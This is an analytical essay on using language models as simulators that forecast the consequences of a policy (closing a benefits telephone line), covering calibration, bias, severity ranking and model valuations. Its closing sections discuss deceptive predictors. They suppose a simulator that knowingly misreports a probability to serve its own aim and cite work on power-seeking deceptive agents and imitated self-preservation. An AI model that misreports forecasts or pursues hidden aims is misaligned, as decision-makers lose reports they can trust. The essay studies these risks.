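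The result is limited evidence about a simulator because correlation measures whether a model gives higher probabilities in the cases where people accept more often, not whether the probabilities are right. If people accept 20%, 40% and 60% of three kinds of offer, a model that predicts 50%, 60% and 70% has a perfect correlation with those rates, even though every prediction is too high. The manager also needs the model to be calibrated, which means that its percentages match the actual frequencies. Shapira and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which calibration got worse as developers tuned their models, but they didn't measure calibration themselves.

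Closing a telephone line is probably more like the long games than the lotteries, because the people affected react to what has already happened. The caller's form may have failed twice, the neighbour may have already helped once, and the charity may have complained before. A base model might therefore estimate the lost claims better, but it would be awkward to use. When Shapira and colleagues loosened the rigid answer format, the share of probability that base models gave to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. A model that unreliable about format would have trouble filling in Sun and colleagues' four fields.

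### Groups that agree too readily

Sun and colleagues' simulator also answers on behalf of the groups an event would affect, so its forecasts depend on how varied and quarrelsome it makes them. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that uses language models as simulated people. In one study it covers, instruction tuning and preference training made the behaviour of several open models less varied. In others, people simulated by safety-trained models avoided partisan and hostile behaviour and settled into polite agreement. This affected both what they said and what they did.

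A simulator with this tendency would underestimate the chance of a protest, a lawsuit or a feud between neighbours over a form, because real people are less agreeable than the trainers wanted the model to be. Giving each simulated person a stronger character is a risky remedy, since Taillandier and colleagues also describe models that turned such characters into caricatures.

Alignment training isn't the only cause. The text a model learns from already pulls its simulated people towards an average person, and the pull is strongest for groups that appear rarely in English-language sources. To detect narrowing from either cause, the review proposes tracking how much the simulated people's views differ:

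index at time t = 1 − (variance of views at time t) / (variance at the start)

If 50 simulated callers rate the closure from 1 to 10 with a variance of 4, and the variance falls to 1 after they talk to one another, the index is 0.75. Real callers might converge too, so this figure indicates a fault only if a comparable group of people stays divided. Taillandier and colleagues propose the index but haven't tested it. They also think unconstrained language models can't yet support precise numerical forecasts of a policy's effects, which would rule out taking a simulator's "5%" at face value.

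### Asking about success and failure separately

People tend to overestimate the chance that things will go well for them. To look for a similar bias in language models, Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios with no known right answer. They asked each model for the probability that the scenario would end well and, in a separate query, for the probability that it would not. The two answers ought to add up to 100. Their score, which they call skew, is

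skew = P(success) − [ 100 − P(failure) ]

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, gave a 72% chance of passing. When asked for the chance of failing instead, it gave 20%, which implies an 80% chance of passing. The skew is therefore 72 − 80 = −8, which is pessimistic, but GPT-5.4's average skew over all 60 scenarios was optimistic, at +10.0.

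By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1, so models from the same company can differ in direction.

These scores probably don't measure optimism. The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gave the student a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing would also score −8. One that answered 95% for passing and 5% for failing would score 0, however badly prepared the student was. Haiku 4.5's estimates averaged about 56% for failure and 50% for success, so its "optimism" came almost entirely from high estimates of failure. Cho and Koshiyama point out that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers, but still classify it as optimistic.

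A positive score means that at least one of the two estimates is too high. The safest reading is that 14 of the models tend to overestimate the probability of whatever the question mentions. A simulator with that tendency could exaggerate harms if the designer only asks about harms. Asking both questions and rescaling the answers so that they add up to 100% would remove the inconsistency, though the rescaled estimates could still be wrong. The student's chance of passing, for example, would become 72 / 92, or 78%.

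Cho and Koshiyama also compared base models with their aligned versions.

| Model | Skew of base version | Skew of aligned version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
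| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |

Alignment training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama write that it "compresses bias" in every Qwen pair, but their figures show this in only three. The other two models moved further from zero, with the 4B model going from almost consistent to −15.5 and the 1.7B model also becoming less consistent. In the two larger Llama pairs, the researchers could read only about 60% of the base models' answers, so those changes are less certain. Still, the changes are large enough that alignment training is unlikely to have one standard effect on probabilities. The effect seems to depend on the developer's training method.

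Three of the Qwen base models scored above +14, so a model can acquire a strong positive skew from learning to predict text, before anyone trains it to please users. This is weak evidence about optimism in the ordinary sense because of the trouble with the measure.

When a scenario in the benchmark stated the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. An office that has figures from earlier closures should give them to the simulator instead of relying on the simulator's own estimate. Cho and Koshiyama also strengthened the evidence for an outcome step by step, which should push the estimate steadily in one direction. In English, the estimates from the five models tested this way moved in the wrong direction in roughly 28% to 33% of the comparisons. A simulator with this fault could rate lost claims as less likely after being told that more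 of the callers have no internet access.

### Plans that succeed only inside the model

A game with fixed rules allows a better test of optimism, because researchers can compare a forecast with what happens. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then carry them out at the same time. A program chose one country's orders for ten phases on a board that a language model predicted. The researchers then replayed the same orders in the real game, where the other six players could respond. A plan succeeded if the country finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

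| Model that predicted the board | What the model was told | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | Own orders only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Everyone's orders | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | Own orders only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | Everyone's orders | 55.6% | 50.6% |

When each model had only its own country's orders as input, it predicted about twice as much success as the plans achieved. The same program succeeded in 65.0% of games when it had access to the real board during play, so the false forecasts also made it play worse.

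Most of the excess disappeared when the model was told what the other players would do. GPT-6-Sol's match of 41.0% and 41.4% looks better than it is, because predicted boards that broke the rules counted as failures and lowered the first figure. The Qwen figures were less affected by this, and their gap shrank from about 41 points to 5. The models seemed optimistic mainly because they couldn't predict their opponents' moves, and almost any plan looks good in a forecast that leaves out other people's interference.

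Ni and colleagues write the problem as a sum over what everyone else might do:

P(outcome | own action) = Σ P(others' actions | own action) · P(outcome | all actions)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a local charity opens a help desk after the benefits office closes its phone line. If it does, 2% of callers will stop claiming benefits, and if it doesn't, 7% will. The correct forecast is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 7% = 5%. A simulator that assumes the charity will help will report 2%, even if it understands the forms and callers perfectly. To estimate the 40% correctly, it has to predict what the charity wants and can afford, so it needs to know other people's values. That knowledge may be hard to use. When GPT-6-Sol was asked to predict the other players' orders first, the share of boards it got entirely right rose only from 7.5% to 11.9%.

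These experiments show that a model can overestimate success for a reason unrelated to pleasing people. The Qwen models learned from records of what had happened in human games and weren't rewarded for predicting good outcomes. The experiments don't compare base models with aligned ones, so they can't show whether alignment training adds to the overestimates.

Language models can also be too confident that nothing will change. Ni and colleagues asked models to forecast prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. When GPT-6-Luna saw only one trader's orders, it predicted no change over 24 hours in 34% of cases, but the price stayed the same in only 3.6%. The models that were prompted without further training overestimated the chance of no change by more as the period got longer. A small model trained on the trading records matched the true frequency of no change over periods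 from five minutes to a day. A simulator with the same fault as the prompted models would be worst at forecasting effects that take years. Training it on records of past outcomes would correct the fault more directly than training it to care about those outcomes.

### Reports that change what the source said

A simulator has to take in the information in the user's message and any attached documents before it can estimate anything. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether aligned models pass on such information unchanged in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. The models summarised both versions. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate note of disagreement.

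Every aligned model was less faithful to the document it had reason to disbelieve. Some refused to write a summary and some hedged, but others reported the opposite of what the document claimed without indicating it. These unmarked reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of the summaries on safety topics by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, between supervised tuning and preference tuning with direct preference optimisation. In supervised tuning, a model learns from example answers.

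To find out how much of this came from safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the safety examples. Leaving them out improved faithfulness on safety topics by 2.2 percentage points after supervised tuning and by 7.5 after preference tuning, but made it slightly worse on factual and mathematical topics. The model's safety score after preference tuning also fell sharply, from 80.1 to 48.4. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred answer worked better, halving the gap in faithfulness between believed and disbelieved documents from 21.6 points to 10.7.

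A summariser should report a false claim as written, but a forecaster that relied on it would forecast badly. This difference matters here because the disbelieved claims were mostly false. If the office's proposal states that every caller has internet access, the simulator shouldn't take that for granted. But if it silently used a different assumption, the manager would have no way to tell why the forecast and the proposal disagree.

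In practice, models may soften claims more often than they reverse them. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared, and the usual failure was to weaken the claim, such as by changing "confirmed" to "alleged". A simulator might do the same to an accurate report that one caller in twenty stopped claiming after an earlier closure. It could write that "some callers may be affected" and then label the event unlikely. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens in forecasts.

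### How much evidence makes a harm "likely"

Even a simulator that estimated every probability perfectly would still have to decide which ones to label low, medium or high. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that such choices can't be free of values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought it obvious that people should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

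The threshold can be calculated. Let M be the cost of failing to flag a harm that happens, and F the cost of flagging one that doesn't. If the harm has probability p, flagging it is worthwhile when

p · M > (1 − p) · F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harm and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging is 50%. If missing the harm is twenty times worse, the threshold drops to 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the 5% chance that a caller stops claiming should be flagged, even though the evidence hasn't changed. A simulator that has to choose a label therefore needs some information about how bad each mistake is, unless someone has already chosen the thresholds for it.

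Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave each decision to the people who face it. No single threshold would suit all those decisions, since a mistake can matter more in some than in others. On this view the simulator should write "5%", and the manager and the accountant could each apply their own threshold to that number.

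Jeffrey's reply is good advice for a designer, but Sun and colleagues' system doesn't follow it. The manager may take "medium" to mean an even chance when the simulator uses it for one in ten. The labels also help decide when the search stops, so labelling an event "low" can amount to deciding that its consequences aren't worth looking for, which is the kind of decision Rudner had in mind. A designer could set numerical boundaries, such as under 10% for "low". The simulator could then apply the labels without weighing how serious a mistake would be, but the designer would have made that value judgement when setting the boundaries. A 1% risk would also get the same label as a 9% one, and a difference of that size can reverse a choice when the worst outcome is bad enough.

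Rudner anticipated the idea of reporting probabilities and replied that a scientist who announces a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, again on incomplete evidence. This objection seems weaker to me than the original argument, since a forecaster can hold a degree of belief without accepting a claim about it, and can give a range when the evidence is limited.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers make value judgements long before they state a conclusion, when they choose methods and classify data. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rats' livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours, so the estimated risk depends on how researchers classify the borderline slides. Counting those slides as cancer makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless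 dose, and leaving them out makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one.

A simulator's estimate of "5%" depends on similar choices about which earlier closures resemble this one and whether someone who skips a single payment has stopped claiming. The designer can make some of these choices by defining the terms, and can ask for an estimate under each definition when the answers differ. Other choices result from training, and neither the designer nor the manager can see them.

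Training a simulator on past outcomes doesn't remove the problem, because someone must choose how to score its forecasts. A common choice is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If the true chance is 5%, a forecast of 5% gets the best average score, 0.0475, but a simulator that always answers 0% averages 0.05, which is hardly worse. The logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to what happened, becomes infinite the first time an event occurs after a forecast of 0%. Both scores are best on average when the forecast matches the true chance, but the logarithmic score can penalize dismissing a rare event far more heavily, so a designer who worries about rare disasters has a reason to prefer it.

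## Rating severity and ranking the consequences

If a simulator predicts that 40 people will go without income, the manager can check the prediction by counting them afterwards. But counting can't show whether a severity rating of "high" was right, because that can be judged only by somebody's values.

Guessing a particular person's rating is still prediction. If the designer asks how this manager would rate three months without income on a scale from 0 to 20, the manager can confirm the answer. But Sun and colleagues ask about the impact on society, and they don't name anyone whose rating could show that the label was wrong.

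### Size and badness

The severity label is described as measuring the "potential magnitude" of an event's consequences. A forecaster could estimate some magnitudes, such as how many people are affected, how long the harm lasts and how much money they lose, but these measures can rank the same events differently.

Suppose closing the telephone line could delay 2,000 payments by a week and leave 40 people without income for three months. The delay affects 50 times as many people and causes more total time without money (2,000 person-weeks, compared with 40 × 13 = 520), but each of the 40 people waits 13 times as long. A simulator could get all of these figures right and still have no basis for ranking the two harms, because the ranking depends on how much harm a thirteenth week without money adds to the first twelve.

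The same week's delay is also worse for some people than for others. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators rate how likely advice is to harm a particular user, separately from its "objective" severity. Its example of nearly certain harm is advising someone with no income to take on a large debt. A simulator could likewise estimate how many of the 2,000 claimants have less than a week's savings. That count would probably help the manager more than a label would.

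Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a severity scale that covered ten areas, from physical injury to privacy and democratic norms. The researchers acknowledge that this involves difficult judgments, such as how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. They gave the experts detailed guidance on what each level meant. This makes the ratings easier to compare, but it also means that the researchers had partly made these judgments themselves before any expert saw the scale.

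### A ranking that hides the worst harm

Suppose the closure may also bring bad press, and the simulator's probabilities all match the manager's. The numbers are invented, and each score is the probability multiplied by the severity.

| Consequence | Probability | Simulator's severity | Simulator's score | Manager's severity | Manager's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 payments arrive a week late | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
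| 40 people have no income for three months | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| The office gets bad press | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the manager is shown only the top two consequences on the simulator's list, the manager reads about the bad press and the late payments. The harm to the 40 people is last on the list, so the manager never learns of it, though the manager would consider it the worst. The expected harm appears to be 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, but by the manager's own values it is 6.2. If the saving in staff time is worth 4 on the same scale, the manager will close the line, but would have kept it open after reading the full list.

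Both columns of scores use the same probabilities, so the error comes wholly from the severities, and better forecasting couldn't have prevented it. A press officer might choose such severities without malice, and so might a model that had learned about office closures mainly from newspapers.

A simulator could agree with the manager about which harm is worst and still rank that harm too low if the severity scale is too short. Sun and colleagues use three levels, and their account of the ranking gives no formula for combining severity with likelihood. If low, medium and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, the designer would in effect have decided that no harm is more than three times as bad as a minor one. The highest possible score for the 40 people would then be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, well below the 1.6 for late payments. Their severity would have to be above 8 for their score to exceed 1.6.

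### Unlikely events and what follows them

Sun and colleagues' search stops when every new event is unlikely, so it can miss a disaster even if the simulator's severity ratings are sound. Suppose the online form relies on a login service that has a 1% chance of failing over a public holiday. The failure alone is only a nuisance, so the simulator correctly rates its severity as low. But half the time it would spread to the payment system and leave the whole region without benefits for a month, which the manager would rate at 2,000. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 10, more than the three consequences in the table combined. If the other new events at that level are also unlikely, the search ends before the simulator reaches the month without benefits, so that event never gets a severity rating.

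The rule also depends on how finely the simulator divides events. If twenty independent faults each have a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one occurs (1 − 0.95²⁰). The search continues if the simulator writes "the form develops a serious fault" as one event, but it may stop if the simulator lists the twenty faults separately. Each likelihood is also conditional on the chain so far, so a single event with a 5% chance can trigger the rule, but a chain of five events with a 40% chance each never does, even though the whole chain has only a 1% chance of happening.

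A more sensible rule would extend a chain as long as

P(chain) · C > t

where C is the worst severity that could still follow and t is the smallest expected harm worth knowing about. If C is 10,000 and t is 1, the simulator follows any chain with a probability above one in 10,000. Both numbers have to come from the judge. The search would be far longer, though, and nobody should put much trust in a language model's estimate of a one-in-10,000 chance. If the judge thinks some outcome is infinitely bad, the search has no reason to stop at all.

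When a system learns its weights from data, rare harms can also end up counting for almost nothing. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decides whether a request to a language model is safe to answer. Models list the good and bad effects of answering on each group of people and label each effect's likelihood, severity and immediacy. A formula then combines the labels into one score, using 28 weights fitted to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Effects with a low likelihood got weights near zero, and the top three of the four severity levels counted equally, so an unlikely catastrophe added almost nothing to the score.

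The system outperformed existing ones at its own task, averaging 0.81 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, while the others stayed below 0.72. But its training labels recorded only whether a prompt was harmful, so the weights that best reproduce them may not be the ones people would choose for comparing a likely nuisance with an unlikely disaster.

### What language models appear to prefer

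When a designer leaves severity to the simulator, the simulator's own valuations may decide what the judge reads. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such valuations in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices:

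P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [ μ(x) − μ(y) ] / √( σ²(x) + σ²(y) ) )

Here μ is the average value a model places on an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies from one answer to the next, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. If two outcomes have average values of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

These numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, these occurred in less than 1% of the sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

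Some of the values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of lives N and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

GPT-4o, now well out of date, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The researchers note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. A designer would therefore learn little by asking the simulator whether it valued everyone equally.

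The ten-to-one figure is less precise than it sounds. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. An exponent of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one and an exponent of 1.6 gives five to one, so a modest error in the fitted curves can halve the rate. The logarithm also shrinks the differences between large numbers. If a simulator valued harms this way, the difference in value between 40 victims and 2,000 would be the same as between one and 50.

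Later research supports the finding that models choose consistently when the question stays the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted values predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The paper also finds that these preferences can fail to motivate the models' behaviour. That would be reassuring in a model that acts, but it is less so in a simulator, whose stated valuation can cause it to leave a harm off the list even if the model would never act on that valuation.

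The values are less stable when the task changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, first with no stated purpose and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order hardly changed (the average correlation between contexts was 0.96), but 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts, and human life was among the least stable subjects. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Dividing the manager's severity of 20 by 2.47 would reduce the score for the 40 people from 4.0 to 1.62, almost level with the late payments.

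Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings changed oddly between contexts. In the school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. In the video script it did so for two regions, and in the other contexts for none. Trhlik and colleagues don't distinguish changes in a model's preferences from changes in its predictions of what the user expects, and they didn't test a policy forecast. Still, a designer has little reason to assume that valuations measured in one setting will hold in another.

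Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, criticise the claim of coherence more directly. They argue that a model which prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models then chose between every version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. Against the same statement, a coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

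On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%. Larger models weren't always more coherent, since GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 58.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.3%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. It may also be unfair to base models. The only one tested, GLM-4.5 Base, passed 10.1% of the time. But the researchers read its preferences from word probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted against it. A rising curve fitted its choices as well as it fitted those of the best models. But even a small dip can matter for a ranking with a cut-off. A simulator might correctly rate three months without income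 as worse than two, but rank only the two-month case above the bad press.

### Comparing model ratings with human ratings

A model's severity ratings need to be similar to people's as well as consistent. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared how harmful 247 people in the UK and 23 language models rated 1,580 associations, such as one between being Jewish and having a high income. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The models tended to rate harm connected with age, religion, immigration status, education and income lower than people did, and harm connected with gender higher.

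Le Jeune and colleagues note that fairness research and safety training have long focused on gender. If that explains the pattern, alignment training may make a model sensitive mainly to the harms its trainers had in mind. Age, education and income are also the characteristics most likely to distinguish callers who can't use an online form. The study concerns stereotypes rather than events, so it is only weak evidence of how a model would rate lost benefits.

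Asking several models may not correct such errors. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that large models' harmfulness ratings agreed with one another but not with those of students or experts. Agreement among the models therefore did not show that their ratings were accurate.

Some reports of good agreement are weaker than they look. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores for 100 counselling conversations with the verdicts of two experts, and found agreement of 77.9% to 86.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.327 to 0.387:

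κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If nearly every conversation is harmful, two raters who call almost everything harmful will usually agree. With 80% observed agreement and 70% expected by chance, kappa is only 0.33. The comparison also reduced the model's five severity levels to harmful or not harmful, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes a bad outcome from a terrible one, as a ranking requires.

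People don't agree perfectly on severity either. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters put the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, but they differed on how severe the harms were, with median ratings from 2 to 4. Agreement on the order isn't enough when the system multiplies severity by probability. Two judges can both rate lost income as more severe than late payments, but one might rate it at 5 and the other at 20. If lost income has a probability of 0.2, it would score 1.0 for the first judge and 4.0 for the second, and only the second would rank it above late payments.

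*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected harm ratings from 100 people for the same 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had selected many borderline cases, and people disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harm. Some of the disagreement was systematic. For example, people who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings. Safety models predicted the ratings better when the researchers adapted the models to individual raters.

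On average, people gave higher ratings to prompts that involved immediate, tangible dangers than to those that involved psychological or social harm. Matching people's initial ratings therefore isn't always the right goal, because a simulator that learned to reproduce the average might underrate the slow and indirect harms that Sun and colleagues built their system to find.

### Whose severities?

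A simulator that shared the manager's values would have rated the severity of lost income at 20, which would have removed the problem in the table, while one that shared the accountant's concern with spending alone would have rated it at 0. Both sets of values are human, so aligning the simulator with "human values" doesn't determine the ranking until someone chooses between them or finds a way to combine them.

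Mazeika and colleagues suggest training a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated from US census profiles. They report that this reduced political bias. Taking severity ratings from such an assembly would at least make their source explicit, but it would still reduce the assembly's disagreements to a single scale.

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, argued against any such scale for high-stakes decisions in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He relies on proofs from population ethics that several attractive principles can't all hold in one complete ranking. One of these proofs, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows:

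1. Start with a group of very happy people. Making them happier still, and adding other people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make the world worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, a world of the same size in which everyone is equally well off, at a very low level, is at least as good.
3. Making everyone in that equal world slightly happier is an improvement.
4. But the original group is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

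The first three steps imply that the last world is better than the first, which contradicts the fourth. Any complete ranking must therefore violate at least one of these principles.

Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open by using a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than another, equal to it, or incomparable with it. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a cycle must stay open. If only one were open, the others would form a chain that settled it.

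Another option is to give each comparison a probability. In the example above, every complete ranking gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong, so the four probabilities of error must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. In general, if a cycle has n + 1 steps, some principle has at least a 1/(n + 1) chance of being violated.

These theorems compare worlds with different numbers of people, so they don't directly apply to closing a telephone line, which doesn't add anyone to the population. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts arise among freedom, fairness, knowledge and other goods. For the benefits office, the disagreement between the manager and the accountant is a stronger reason to distrust a single ranking than the theorems are.

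### Deciding what the judge should see

The simplest remedy is to drop the severity label and report the size of each consequence instead. The manager would read that there is a 20% chance that 40 people will have no income for 13 weeks, and could decide how bad that is. Language models can help collect such figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses one to extract quantities of harm from accident reports and add them up. The paper compares its labels with those of human raters, but warns that it tested only one model in one run.

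Some harms are hard to describe by size. A caller's humiliation has no obvious unit, and measuring harm by money lost understates harm to poor people. Listing sizes also gives the manager more to read. If the list must be shortened, someone has to choose which measure of size to use, and using person-weeks would again favour the late payments.

The manager could instead supply the severities in advance, and the system could use only those for the cut, so the simulator would need none of its own. With the manager's ratings of 2, 20 and 1, the 40 people go to the top of the list. But like any checklist, the manager's ratings will have gaps, so the system should report anything that fits none of the manager's categories instead of scoring it zero.

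A designer could have a language model fill such gaps by applying the manager's stated values to new harms. However, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that when a model works from someone's description of their preferences, its judgments can conflict between prompts. The manager would at least want to see which severities the model supplied.

When several people have a stake in the decision, the system can keep every item that any of them would rate as severe. Suppose a press officer has the simulator's values from the table. The manager's top two items are the lost income and the late payments, and the press officer's are the bad press and the late payments, so the system keeps all three. This protects a minority's concerns without requiring everyone to agree on a scale. But ten sets of values with five items each can produce a list of up to 50, and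 anyone whose values aren't included gets no protection.

A partial order ranks one consequence above another only if everyone agrees. The manager and the press officer disagree about every pair in the table, so none of the three consequences there could be cut. Wear on the telephone handsets could be cut, because both of them consider it trivial. A partial order removes the consequences nobody cares about, but the remaining list may still be long.

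Eckersley thinks the hardest problem is what a system should do when its options are incomparable. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better action, but he calls none of these ideal. The problem is smaller for a simulator than for a system that has to act, because a simulator can list both consequences and leave the choice to the judge.

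## Checking whether the simulator has aims of its own

A simulator that doesn't share the manager's values might have no preference about the telephone line, or it might prefer one outcome. For example, its training might have left it favouring whatever saves the office money. It might then correctly predict that 5% of callers will stop claiming, but report 3%. The expected harm would appear to be 4.5 per caller instead of 6.5. If the saving in staff time were worth 5, the manager would close the line.

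An honest mistake of the same size would do the same damage in this case. But over many decisions, honest mistakes tend to go in both directions, while a simulator with an aim would err in the same direction every time. Sun and colleagues' claim therefore requires a simulator that not only lacks human values but also either has no aims its forecasts could serve or reports what it expects regardless of its aims.

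### Learning from text that already exists

When a language model trains on a newspaper article, it guesses the next word, and the training program compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the model's parameters. The article is already written, so the guess can't change the real word. Some alignment researchers conclude that this kind of training gives a model no preference about what happens. Training on forecasts of next month's share prices would be different, because a model could score better by making forecasts that influence those prices.

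The usual way of adjusting a model's parameters during training gives some further protection. It calculates how each parameter affected the prediction, following only the intended steps of the computation. If a model got a better score by corrupting the computer's memory, this method wouldn't systematically reinforce the trick, whereas trial and error would.

But a model could acquire an aim that its training never rewarded. Many different networks could predict the same text equally well, and training might produce one with aims because it happened to be simpler. Defenders of pure prediction reply that planning to change the world takes extra machinery, which doesn't help a model predict an article that has already been written. Critics answer that the model would have this machinery anyway, because predicting people requires predicting their plans, but neither side has proved its case.

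The argument also doesn't cover most commercial models, because they are trained on human feedback. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that such training rewards answers for their effect on the person who rates them. GPT-4o-mini, Sun and colleagues' simulator, was trained this way. Bengio and colleagues suspect that even the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate human writing, is risky because the model may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

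### Characters with aims

A novelist can write a murderer's letters without wanting to kill anyone. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes the same distinction between a language model and the characters it writes. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues basically agree.

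A model with no aims of its own could still produce a slanted forecast, because it has to infer from the prompt who is writing, and a press officer would list different consequences from a debt adviser. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The model had the same knowledge of alignment both times, but the second prompt implied a different kind of document.

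The manager's prompt could therefore affect the forecast even if it added no facts about the callers. A designer can ask for the work of a careful analyst with no stake in the decision, but the model may still predict what such analysts usually publish.

### What the predictor is, and whom it predicts

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a language model could internally be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that tries to maximise its accuracy over the long run, or a deceptive agent that seeks power. Any of these could write the same plausible forecast for the benefits office, but their answers would differ in unfamiliar situations or when a misleading answer would serve an aim. An agent that tried to maximise long-run accuracy might give a worse answer today to make tomorrow's questions easier. A myopic predictor would not do this, because it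 makes each prediction as accurate as it can and ignores later ones.

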